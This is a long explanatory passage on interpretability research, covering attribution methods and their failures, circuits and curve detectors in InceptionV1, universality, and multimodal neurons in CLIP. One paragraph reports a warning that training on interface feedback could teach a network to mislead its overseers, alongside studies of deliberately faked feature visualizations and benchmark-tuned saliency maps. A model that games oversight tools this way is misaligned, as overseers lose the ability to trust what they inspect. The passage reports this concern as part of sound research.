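*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) addresses part of this problem by factorizing the activations that many inputs produce in a language model's MLP layer, so its groups are not specific to one input. Activations in these layers are often negative, so it uses semi-nonnegative factorization, which lets the recipes contain negative numbers. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a theoretical argument for grouping. It proves that attributions to single features fail even for some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, whereas attributions to groups can succeed.

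### When the credits do not add up

Grouping does not correct a misleading attribution. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) outputs 1 when a = b = 1. Raising either input slightly raises the output by the same amount, so both gradients are 1 and each input gets an attribution (input × gradient) of 1. The attributions add up to 2, although the output is only 1.

Each credit correctly measures how much the output falls when a or b alone drops to zero. If a does, the output becomes ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0, a fall of 1, and the same is true of b. But the credits are not shares of the output. A reader could easily mistake them for shares, because the interface displays them side by side as amounts of evidence.

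An obvious remedy is to start with both inputs at zero and add them one at a time. Adding a first leaves the output at zero, and adding b then raises it to 1, so b gets all the credit. In the opposite order, a gets it all. This is path dependence: the attribution depends on the route from the starting point to the actual input. Integrated gradients, a widely used method, raises all the inputs together in a straight line and averages the gradient along the way:

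attribution(a) = (a − a₀) · ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂a dt

Here a₀ is the starting value and t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the actual input. In the example, the gradient is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second, so each input gets 0.5 and the credits add up to 1. But if the path starts from a = 1 and b = 0, b again gets all the credit. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) count the starting point and the path among five choices, often unstated, that are built into attribution methods, and conclude that no method is free of assumptions. They also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

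*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges path dependence but argues that attribution between adjacent layers is on "firm grounding", since each layer is almost a linear function of the one before it. Before the ReLU, a neuron's sum is exactly linear. In the example, a contributes 1, b contributes 1 and the bias contributes −1, whatever the order, which add up to the output of 1. The credits came to 2 only because they left out the bias. Path dependence arises when the sum crosses zero. Between adjacent layers each neuron has only one such threshold, while an attribution from mixed4d to the label passes through many layers of them.

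Even consecutive named layers in GoogLeNet are not always adjacent in this sense. Most channels in mixed4d take their input from a small intermediate layer with its own ReLUs. For layers further apart, the researchers did not think path dependence dominated, because in their experience attribution from high-level features to the output had been much more consistent than attribution to the input.

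### The researchers' own doubts

The article also discusses whether its interfaces can be trusted. The semantic dictionary relies on each neuron meaning roughly the same thing in every image, and on its picture showing that meaning accurately. The researchers had found that many of GoogLeNet's neurons had a clear meaning but that many others, including the polysemantic ones, did not. The article suggests showing several pictures for these neurons, or using directions instead of single neurons. It adds that detectors can be useful without being perfect, and that seeing one misfire can be informative.

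The article says there "doesn't seem to be a clear right answer" about which attribution method to use, and that recent work had found many of the current methods unreliable. Its own formula was a placeholder that a better method could replace.

Since a computer can calculate gradients through the interface, people could use the interface to give feedback on how a network reaches its decisions, and so train it to decide "for the right reasons". The article's most far-reaching warning is that such training could reward the network for looking right in the interface, and that the network might learn to mislead its overseers.

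Later studies demonstrate related failures, though none trained a network on feedback from this interface. Geirhos and colleagues deliberately built a network with false feature visualizations but barely changed its accuracy. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) examines saliency maps tuned to do well on a standard test, which reveals the pixels a map ranks highest and measures how quickly the network's confidence rises. Tuned maps could score among the best by triggering computation that the original image does not support. In both cases, a good result on the visible measure did not reflect what the network does with ordinary images.

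### Randomizing the network

Seven months after the article, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a simple test for attribution methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A map that explains what a network has learned should change when the network's weights are replaced with random ones. They randomized the image network Inception v3 block by block, starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, so that there was no general relationship between images and labels to learn.

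Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map no matter how much of the network was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no neural network.

With input times gradient, the pixel version of the 2018 formula, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks. But the signs of the attributions became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues explain that the object's shape remains visible because the input dominates the product, and where a pixel is zero, the attribution is zero whatever the gradient.

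The same arithmetic applies inside the network, although the study tested only maps over pixels. A floppy-ear channel has zero activation away from the ears, so multiplying its activations by any gradient, even a random one, gives a map that highlights ears. The map is good evidence that the channel responded to ears, but only weak evidence that ears mattered to the label. The sign and relative size of the attributions contain the information about the later layers, but a viewer is less likely to notice these than a familiar shape.

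*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome of these tests depends on the images and the task. On images designed to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed too. A method may fail on ordinary photographs partly because its maps highlight the main object in any network. Newer methods can still fail. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of the image network VGG16 and found that maps from one of its own methods, SplitLRP, hardly changed, with similarity scores of about 0.99 and 1.00 out of 1.

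The blog post described the 2018 techniques as "almost a kind of MRI for neural networks". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which a standard analysis of MRI scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. It recommends that researchers compare any explanation with what the same method produces for a randomized network.

### What attribution cannot establish

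Passing a randomization test shows only that a map depends on the weights. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether attributions tell a user how the output would change if a feature changed. Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output on a baseline, a chosen set of comparison inputs. When the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a linear method gives each feature the attribution it would get on its own. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the others.

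The problem can arise with a single feature. Suppose two loan models use only income, and both give an approval score of 0.2 at the baseline income and 0.6 at the applicant's income. By completeness, the attribution is 0.4 for both. Yet around the applicant's income, one model's score may be rising and the other's falling, so the applicant can't learn from the attribution whether a higher income would help.

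The theorem extends this to any model class rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, which covers ordinary neural networks. For any rule that uses only the attribution to tell rising models from falling ones, the worst-case rates of correct answers satisfy:

(rate for rising models) + (rate for falling models) ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Linear models are an exception, because their slope is the same everywhere.

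This is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to chance. The features in the image experiments were single pixels, which the 2018 article had already rejected as units of explanation. The experiments therefore don't show how well attributions to a floppy-ear detector would do.

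The theorem doesn't apply to activation times gradient, because that method isn't complete. In the ReLU example, its credits add up to 2 instead of 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can be used to answer questions about sufficiently small changes. Someone explaining a decision therefore has to choose between credits that add up to the output and credits that describe what a small change would do.

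Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) examine how far a gradient's information extends in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, which covers models of tabular data. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone would have allowed. For a linear function, the prediction and the gradient together determine the whole function. If a person knows only that the function is differentiable, the gradient rules out nothing, because the function could bend immediately beyond the point where it was computed. Gradients become informative again if there is a known limit on how large they are and how quickly they change. Günther and colleagues think this matters little for debugging, but a lot in legal settings, where recipients expect explanations that don't mislead them. Someone with the full network could try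 to establish such a limit on the gradients, but an applicant who receives only the explanation could not.

### Attribution in current research

Researchers still use the 2018 approximation, now mostly on language models. To find out what a component does, they can replace its activation with the one from a different input and rerun the model, a technique known as activation patching. Because that takes one run per component, they often estimate the result as the change in activation times the gradient:

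estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂y/∂a

If the new activation a′ is zero, this is the 2018 formula with its sign reversed.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared such estimates with real interventions on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7 and 69 per cent of the range of true effects. In the small language model GPT-2, the estimate for one attention head was 4.4 times too small, which moved the head from seventh place to 27th. Most of the error came from nonlinearities in the layers between the component and the output, and hardly any from the component itself. This fits the argument made in 2018 that adjacent layers are safer, but suggests that the 2018 researchers' confidence about more distant layers may not carry over to language models.

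Zhang and Wang propose a correction that accounts for how the gradient changes. Applied in five small steps, it reduced the error on one GPT-2 task from 18 to 3 per cent, but only from 69 to 64 per cent on a test of factual recall in another model, Pythia-410M. The correction assumes smooth functions, so it would not help with ReLU(a + b − 1), whose gradient is constant on each side of the threshold. *RelP* (2025) instead replaces the gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for passing credit backwards through a network, and gets closer to the results of real interventions.

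The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) reports recent calls for interpretability researchers to make claims that others can falsify and reproduce. For a single decision by a network as small as GoogLeNet, an expert can get reproducible numbers without the gradient approximation by removing each of mixed4d's 528 channels in turn. This takes 528 extra runs, and anyone who removes the channels in the same way will get the same numbers. But removing one input at a time would still credit each input of ReLU(a + b − 1) with 1, even though removing both also lowers the output by only 1. Finding this out requires testing pairs, and mixed4d has 139,128 pairs of channels.

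## Reading circuits from the weights of an image classifier

Removing channels one at a time shows how much each one mattered to a label, but not how the network computes one feature from another. The weights contain that information, and they stay the same for every photograph. If researchers could read them, one explanation would cover many decisions, and another expert with a copy of the network could check it.

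### Three speculative claims

The three claims that Olah and colleagues called speculative are:

- Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, which are often single neurons, and researchers can study and understand them rigorously.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study and understand. Many of the circuits in the early work have fewer than a dozen features.
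- Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. This is the universality claim.

The essay compares these claims to three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of his survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. The researchers wanted to state their own view just as strongly, even if they risked being wrong. They also meant their own claims partly as advice about how to study networks. This makes the claims harder to refute, because advice can be useful even if networks also contain things that nobody can interpret.

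The method depends most on the first two claims. In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes reverse engineering a network as two difficult steps, first understanding all the neurons correctly and then understanding the weights that connect them. Mislabeling a neuron therefore leads researchers to misread every weight attached to it. If the universality claim proved false, researchers could still study circuits, but they would have to start again with each new network.

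### Seven arguments about curve detectors

Curve detectors became the main test case because they fall between edge detectors, which almost everyone accepts, and detectors for ears or faces, which many researchers doubted. Ten neurons in InceptionV1's layer mixed3b respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves. Four concern the neurons' responses:

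- Feature visualizations of the neurons show curves.
- Photographs that activate a neuron strongly contain curves at the expected orientation. Those that activate it moderately tend to contain imperfect or slightly rotated curves.
- Drawings of curves activate the neurons only near the expected orientation, and straight lines and sharp corners never activate them strongly.
- When researchers rotate a photograph that activates one neuron, its activation gradually falls and the activation of the neuron for the next orientation rises.

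The other three concern the weights:

- The weights leading into the neurons form a recognisable procedure for finding curves.
- Neurons in later layers that rely on the curve detectors respond to things made of curves, such as circles and spirals.
- Researchers who follow the same procedure and set the weights by hand get neurons that behave much like the originals.

Looking only at a network's responses can mislead researchers. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) describes a layer that detects snouts, fur and eyes but not whole heads. A probe trained on that layer could still predict dogs' heads accurately from the parts, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the layer had a dog-head detector. Researchers could see from the weights that the network combines the parts later.

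*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines how curve-detecting neurons respond, focusing mostly on one neuron, 3b:379, which fires in 11 per cent of cases. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each activated the neuron. Images that activated it strongly reliably contained a curve. But strong activations are rare, and most of the curves in the dataset seemed to activate the neuron weakly or not at all.

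The researchers argue that counting images gives too much importance to those that barely activate the neuron. They instead weight each image by how strongly it activates the neuron. If a neuron outputs 20 on 90 images and 400 on another 10, the second group makes up a tenth of the images but 69 per cent of the total activation. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the total activation of 3b:379.

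The other 45 per cent came from images that Cammarata had put in other groups. The article attributes this to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. As evidence, it presents pictures of the earlier features that contributed to the activation, which show faint curves that Cammarata had missed. He had begun to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the test hard to fail, because the researchers resolve conflicts between his labels and the neuron's activations in favour of the activations. The pictures also rely on the labels given to the earlier neurons.

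Drawings gave clearer results, because the researchers could control every property of the curve. Some simple drawings produced activations 24 standard deviations above the average for the dataset. Changing the colour or brightness made little difference, but barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could move the activation by several standard deviations. The article concludes that the detectors are fragile. Drawings of angles also partly activated the detectors when one side lined up with part of the expected curve.

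### How a grid of weights finds a curve

The weights explain the response to angles. Each curve detector reads a patch of 5 × 5 positions, so 25 weights connect it to each channel in the previous layer, mixed3a. Some of those channels are simpler, early curve detectors. The grid below is invented, but it follows the pattern Olah and colleagues found between an early curve detector and a full one with the same orientation. In this example, both respond to an arch.

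| | Far left | Left | Centre | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second row | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Middle row | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Fourth row | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom row | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The positive weights form an arch. If the photograph contains an arch of the right size, the early detector responds at each point along it, with activations of perhaps 0.5, 0.8, 1, 0.8 and 0.5. Each activation is multiplied by a weight of 2, so the sum is 2 × 3.6 = 7.2.

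A photograph of overlapping roof tiles might produce the same five activations, but stacked in the centre column. The small curves then don't line up along a larger one, and the sum is 0.8 × 2 − 1 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, which ReLU sets to zero. The full detector responds when a short curve touches the path of the longer curve at each point, which the essay describes as looking for "tangent curves". One side of an angle can match part of the path, so an angle produces a weaker response.

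Another grid connects the full detector to the early detector for upside-down arches. Its weights are negative along the same path, so a curve that bends the wrong way lowers the sum. This agrees with the photographs that gave 3b:379 its lowest sums, which contained curves more than 45 degrees from its preferred orientation. The whole pattern of weights rotates to match each detector's orientation. The researchers call this equivariance, and because of it, someone who understands one curve detector largely understands the other nine.

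These grids approximate the network's own weights. A small intermediate layer with its own ReLU comes just before the curve detectors, as it does for most channels in mixed4d. The researchers ignored that ReLU and multiplied together the weights on either side of the layer. *Curve Detectors* similarly treats each detector's sum as a linear function of mixed3a. The grids show the general pattern, but the exact effect of an early curve detector depends on the photograph.

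### Writing the weights by hand

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) tests this reading by building a network from it. The researchers wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, without copying them from InceptionV1. The hand-written network combines edges into lines, lines into early curves, and lines and early curves into full curve detectors. On drawings with a range of radii and orientations, its curve neurons approximated those in InceptionV1, but they lacked the same tolerance of different colours and textures.

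The working detector is strong evidence that the procedure is sufficient to detect simple curves, because a vague or badly mistaken account of the weights would not have produced one. It is weaker evidence about what InceptionV1 does, because different weights can produce similar responses. The difference in tolerance suggests that some of the original's weights have functions missing from the hand-written version. A more demanding test is to put the artificial neurons into the original network. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that researchers could replace the part they had understood with hand-written weights in this way.

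### Left-facing and right-facing dogs

InceptionV1 has to distinguish about a hundred breeds of dog, and many of its neurons respond to parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues describe a circuit across four layers that recognises dogs' heads. For three layers, it has separate, mirror-image pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. The circuit then combines them in neurons that respond to a head facing either way.

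A simplified version, with l and r for the evidence that a head faces left or right, is:

left = ReLU(l − r), right = ReLU(r − l), head = left + right

A dog facing left might give l = 0.9 and r = 0.2, so the left pathway outputs 0.7, the right pathway outputs 0, and the head neuron outputs 0.7. A dog facing right gives the same result with the pathways exchanged. A jumble of snouts, eyes and fur might give 0.9 for both l and r, so both pathways output 0 and so does the head neuron. A neuron that added l and r would output 1.8 for the jumble and 1.1 for the dog.

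The researchers call this pattern "unioning over cases". They were surprised that training produced it, because a neuron that responded to any jumble of dog parts would have been simpler. The weights also depend on position. For example, neurons for a head with a neck respond to the head only on the correct side of the neck. The diagram of two pathways is incomplete, because some parts of heads also influence the later neurons without passing through either pathway.

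Unioning over cases and equivariance are motifs, a term from biology for patterns that recur in a complex network. Superposition is another, which Olah and colleagues illustrated with a circuit that spreads a car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. They thought motifs might eventually matter more than individual circuits, because understanding one motif helps explain every circuit that contains it.

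### Predicting the effect of an edit

Researchers disagree about how to judge this kind of work. Some want a benchmark that scores interpretability methods, and others want to study whether the methods help users. Olah and colleagues propose the standard of natural science, in which researchers make falsifiable claims about a network, as a biologist would about an organism. They answer the complaint that their results are too qualitative by pointing out that Robert Hooke's drawings of cells under a microscope were also qualitative and still changed biology. Those drawings led biologists to discoveries they could then test, so the comparison supports exploring networks this way but doesn't show that any particular circuit is real.

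Explanations of circuits are falsifiable because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. The circuit in the arch example is small enough to make this prediction with simple arithmetic. Setting the centre weight in the second row to zero should lower the response to an arch from 7.2 to 5.2 and leave the response to the roof tiles at zero.

Olah reported that when researchers removed the dog-head circuit's detector for a head and neck facing right, the network misclassified animals facing right. This result is expected if the circuit has separate pathways for the two directions. If the neuron had responded to dog fur in general, removing it should also have hurt the classification of animals facing left. To tell these accounts apart, researchers have to test photographs of animals facing both ways, preferably after stating the error rates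 they expect.

### What a circuit leaves out

The mixed3a layer has 256 channels, so the multiplied-out grids for each curve detector contain 6,400 weights. The tangent-curve account explains the largest of these, but Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they do not understand the role of many smaller ones. Small weights can add up. For example, 400 weights of 0.01, each applied to an activation of 1, would add 4 to a sum to which the arch contributes 7.2.

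*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* measured how many connections a network needs to recognise a whole category. The researchers removed connections and tested how well the remaining circuit could replace the original output unit. A median of 5 per cent of connections was enough to reach 85 per cent of the full network's score, which suggests that a small circuit can do most of the computation for a category.

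However, the score often rose above the full network's as the researchers removed connections. At its peak, the median score was 188 per cent of the original, with a median of 13.3 per cent of connections left. A circuit that scores so much higher than the network does not describe it accurately. The researchers suggest that inhibition resolves conflicts between competing pathways in the full network, and a pruned circuit would lose much of this inhibition. An explanation based only on the pruned circuit could omit evidence against the label.

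The amount of labour required is also a serious limitation. The researchers expected to understand the curve detectors in a week, but spent months on ten neurons. By mid-2020, Olah estimated they understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. He also said that nobody fully understood any non-trivial network. At the time of the 80,000 Hours interview in 2021, the largest circuit that researchers had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

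Defenders reply that most of the effort went into detail. *Curve Detectors* reports that the researchers understood the basics at first glance, and that the main function of other neuron families is usually as easy to see. Olah said in the interview that people might be willing to do a large manual audit if the stakes were high enough. But a quick look at a neuron relies on visualizations and the examples that activate it most, and the weaknesses of these methods led researchers to examine the weights.

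Even a perfect account of the curve circuit would leave most of a decision unexplained. The circuit ends at mixed3b, seven more blocks of layers follow before the label, and many neurons in those blocks respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could turn statements about a network's behaviour into statements about circuits.

The circuits for whole categories in *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* reach the output, but the overlap between circuits for different categories ranged from less than 1 per cent to more than 99 per cent. If two categories share nearly all their connections, a list of the connections will not explain why the network chose one label over the other. Explaining that choice would also require the activations and weights for the particular photograph.

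### Gaps between the curve detectors

Sparse autoencoders later showed that the list of ten curve detectors was incomplete. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features from a larger dictionary. *Curve Detectors* had reported two large gaps and some smaller ones in the orientations that the ten neurons covered, and suggested that "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two orientations, helped fill them.

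Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1 and found features that closely matched the known curve detectors, and others that filled several gaps in that set. One double-curve neuron separated mainly into three features. Two each responded to a single curve, and the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was an autoencoder error. Increasing the sparsity penalty lowered that feature's maximum activation and raised those of the other two.

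Gorton calls this a very early report, and its evidence consists of selected examples. Still, if studying neurons one at a time missed some of the layer's curve features, a circuit diagram showing only connections between neurons would miss them too.

A widely available copy of InceptionV1, converted from one software framework to another, handled one normalization step slightly differently from the original. This changed the network's behaviour significantly, so Gorton had to correct it before comparing results. Researchers repeating such work therefore need to check that they are examining the same network.

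### Do the same circuits form in other networks?

Olah and colleagues gave anecdotal evidence for universality. They had seen the same low-level features in AlexNet, VGG19, ResNetV2-50 and other networks, some trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes, instead of ImageNet. They warned that neurons in two networks can be highly correlated but detect different things, such as fur in one and dogs' bodies in the other. A convincing test would find the same features across several layers of many networks and show that similar weights connect them.

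*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) does part of that test. It describes 15 neurons in mixed3a that respond to fine detail on one side and a smoother pattern on the other, such as a hummingbird's feathers against a blurred background. The researchers had not expected such neurons, so they are less likely to have read a familiar idea into the network.

These detectors take their input mainly from two groups of neurons in the previous layer, one for fine textures and one for coarse textures. A detector that responds to fine detail on the left has positive weights for the fine-texture neurons on the left and negative weights for them on the right. Its weights for the coarse-texture neurons have the opposite signs. The next layer uses the detectors mainly to find the edges of objects. Of the 20 neurons in that layer with the strongest connections to the detectors, eight help detect boundaries,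 usually regardless of which side is sharper.

The researchers found similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through each network. They also applied non-negative matrix factorization to the weights of AlexNet and versions of InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, and found the same fine and coarse groups in each. The factorization returns two groups when asked for two, but it doesn't require them to divide into fine and coarse patterns. The matching groups are better evidence than similar neurons alone because they also show similarities in how the networks build those neurons. However, this evidence covers only one simple feature in a few networks.

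Larger comparisons have looked at features, not the weights between them. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared 162 models. Individual neurons have no fixed counterparts in other models, so the researchers summarised each model with 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the others. Some interpretable dimensions were common to many models, and others were specific to particular models. No single factor among architecture, training objective, training data, model size and performance explained which dimensions were universal.

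Another approach is to train one sparse autoencoder on several vision models at once. According to *SPARC* (2025), such "universal" autoencoders have found interpretable features that the models share. Because the method is designed to find shared features, it shows that they exist but is less suited to measuring how much the models differ.

Universality affects how much work it takes to explain a new network. In its strongest form, it would let researchers compile what Olah and colleagues call a "periodic table of visual features" and reuse it for each new network. The 2026 comparison supports an intermediate position, in which some knowledge transfers but an expert still has to check which features are specific to a particular network.

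### The search in animal brains

Some features also have counterparts in animals. Neuroscientists found neurons that respond to curves before anyone looked for them in InceptionV1. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* tested the units of an image classifier as a physiologist would test brain cells. Many responded to the curvature of a boundary wherever it appeared, and were nearly as selective as the best examples from V4, a middle stage of the primate visual system.

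High-low frequency detectors offered a harder test of universality, because researchers had described them in artificial networks first. Some neuroscientists told the *Zoom In* team that biologists might later find these detectors in brains. *Zoom In* said that a successful prediction of this kind would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality.

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) reported a similar finding in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They recorded neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice as the mice looked at 5,100 photographs, and trained a model, called a digital twin, to predict the responses. For each neuron, they used the twin to generate 20 images that differed as much as possible but that it predicted would all activate the neuron strongly. They then showed the images to the same mice.

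For many neurons, one part of the generated images kept a fixed pattern, while the other could contain almost any piece of a particular texture. New images built this way produced 86 per cent of the response to the originals, compared with 31 per cent for images that used texture throughout. For about three-quarters of the neurons, the textured part had finer detail than the fixed part. The digital twins also predicted that nearly all the neurons would respond most strongly to image crops that contained an object's boundary.

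The resemblance is striking, especially since the method did not start by looking for contrasts between fine and coarse detail. But the match is only partial, because the mouse neurons need a specific pattern in one part, whereas the detectors in InceptionV1 combine general groups of fine and coarse textures. For about a fifth of the mouse neurons, the strongest predicted response was to a boundary where only the pattern's orientation changed. The boundary predictions also come from the twins, which are convolutional networks too and might share some of InceptionV1's tendencies. Ding and colleagues partly addressed this concern by changing the twin's design, and the new version produced similar images.

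They also used a separate dataset to examine the connections between neurons in a mouse's visual cortex. Neurons tended to tolerate more variation in an image than the neurons that supplied their input. The neurons at the final step of InceptionV1's dog-head circuit also tolerate more variation than their inputs, since they respond to heads facing either way. But the trend in mice is an average across many neurons, and the universality claim about circuits would require similar connections between the same features in both systems.

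## Multimodal neurons in CLIP and later vision-language models

Curve detectors resemble brain cells that respond to simple visual patterns. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported a resemblance at a much more abstract level. They found neurons in an image network that respond to one subject, such as Spider-Man, in photographs, drawings and written words. The network is part of CLIP, a model OpenAI had announced two months earlier. Someone affected by a decision could probably follow an explanation based on such neurons more easily than one about curves and textures, if the neurons' labels were accurate.

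### Matching images with captions

CLIP has two parts. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. Training compares the lists by their cosine similarity, as Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) explain in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*:

sim = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u is the image's list and v is the caption's. The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the products. The bottom adjusts for each list's overall size, or magnitude. Suppose a picture of a spider gives (0.6, 0.8), the caption "a spider" gives (0.8, 0.6) and the caption "a bowl of soup" gives (0.8, −0.6). Each list has a magnitude of 1, so the spider caption scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the soup caption scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Training adjusts both encoders so that images score higher with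 their own captions than with those of other images.

Once trained, CLIP can sort pictures into categories its developers never specified, which researchers call zero-shot classification. A user writes a sentence for each category, such as "A photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the one most similar to the picture.

InceptionV1 learned from 1,000 fixed labels and could do well without recognising any writing. CLIP learned from internet captions, which also mention celebrities, cities, brands and moods. Captions about Spider-Man may accompany a comic panel, a photograph of someone in costume and a poster bearing his name, so the image encoder has to give all three similar lists of numbers. A neuron that responds to all three is a convenient way to do that. Goh and colleagues also examined an experimental version of CLIP trained to predict captions word by word. Its features looked similar, which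 suggests that the captions matter more than the task of matching them to images.

However, training only judges the final lists. Nothing in it requires a concept to have a neuron of its own.

### Spider-Man and Halle Berry

The researchers found multimodal neurons in CLIP models of several sizes but focused on a mid-sized one, RN50-x4, an enlarged version of the convolutional network ResNet-50. They studied the last convolutional layer of its image encoder and called each of that layer's 2,560 channels a neuron. The best-known multimodal neuron is neuron 244, the Spider-Man neuron.

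They compared it with a neuron in a human brain that Quiroga and colleagues had described in the journal *Nature* in 2005, using electrodes implanted in patients. That neuron responded to the actress Halle Berry. They also compared both with a face detector in InceptionV1:

| | Neuron in a human brain | CLIP neuron 244 | InceptionV1 neuron 483 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Halle Berry, including in costume | Spider-Man in costume, and spiders | People's faces |
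| Drawings | Sketches of Halle Berry | Comics and drawings of Spider-Man, and spider icons | No significant response |
| Written words | "Halle Berry" | "spider" and other words | No significant response |

The words in this comparison are part of the picture, so the image encoder has to recognise them from their shapes. A match between a picture and a typed caption would have been less surprising, since CLIP is trained to produce such matches.

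Unlike the brain cell, which responded to Halle Berry's name but not to other names, CLIP's neurons also respond, more weakly, to related subjects. A Barack Obama neuron responds to Michelle Obama, and a neuron for morning responds to pictures of breakfast. Goh and colleagues avoid the term "concept neuron" because it might encourage people to read too much into these units. They compare the neurons to topics, which have a central subject and a wide range of loosely related ones. The label "Spider-Man" therefore fits the strongest activations of neuron 244 better than the weaker ones.

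To see how typical such neurons were, the researchers classified a sample of 50 from the layer. They judged 76 per cent to be interpretable, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 64 to 88 per cent. Another 18 per cent were polysemantic but had recognisable parts, and the remaining 6 per cent made no sense to them. Some polysemantic neurons joined concepts with similar names, such as Philadelphia, the Philippines and Philip. The researchers made these judgements themselves, using feature visualizations and the images and words that activated each neuron most.

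### Person, region and emotion neurons

Goh and colleagues sorted the neurons by hand into families, including religions, brands, art styles, holidays and colours. They studied the person, region and emotion families in the most detail.

CLIP represents most people it recognises with a combination of neurons rather than a dedicated one. Donald Trump was the only person with his own neuron in every CLIP model the team examined. To study that neuron, they collected about 650 images spanning its full range of activations and labelled them without seeing how strongly each one activated it. Over 90 per cent of the images that activated it more than 30 standard deviations above zero related to Trump. Images of people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence, activated it more weakly. Photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags pushed the neuron's sum well below zero.

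This procedure does not rely only on the images that activate a neuron most. But it measures how often images at a given activation level show Trump, not how often pictures of Trump activate the neuron. The researchers therefore also searched for photographs of 11 public figures speaking at a microphone and measured the neuron's response to each person. The strength of the response roughly matched how closely the researchers themselves associated that person with Trump.

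Region neurons respond to place names, architecture, clothing, wildlife and the faces of a region's most common ethnic group. Many also respond to their region on an unlabelled world map. On a fairly conservative definition, they make up about 4 per cent of the layer. RN50-x4 has three such neurons for different parts of Africa, and the team labelled more than 400 images for the one that seemed to represent East Africa. Flags, country names and other national symbols produced its strongest activations. Medium activations, which are far more common, seemed to be mostly about ethnicity, so someone who looked only at the top images would mistake its usual response for a response to place.

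The emotion neurons respond to faces, body language, drawings and words. A happiness neuron responds to smiles and the word "joy", and a surprise neuron responds to "OMG!" and mostly hidden faces. Goh and colleagues stress that these neurons detect cues associated with an emotion, which the person in the picture may not feel.

### Visualizing one form at a time

A neuron that responds to faces, logos and words is difficult to picture, because ordinary feature visualization tends to mix these forms together or show only one. Goh and colleagues developed faceted feature visualization to produce a separate image for each form. They first gather example images of a theme, such as faces or text, and train a linear classifier to distinguish them from other images using the activations of an earlier layer. The search for an image then maximizes:

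f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Here x is the image, g(x) is the earlier layer's activations, and f computes the neuron's activation from them. The classifier's weights are w, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The product in the brackets is activation times gradient, the attribution formula from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. The second term therefore increases with features that both belong to the chosen theme and raise the neuron's activation. When the theme is faces, for example, eyes increase the term only if they help activate the neuron.

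The researchers found that this gave much better pictures than simply rewarding the theme. But they still choose the theme in advance, so a picture of a face shows what kind of face would activate the neuron, but not how often faces activate it in practice.

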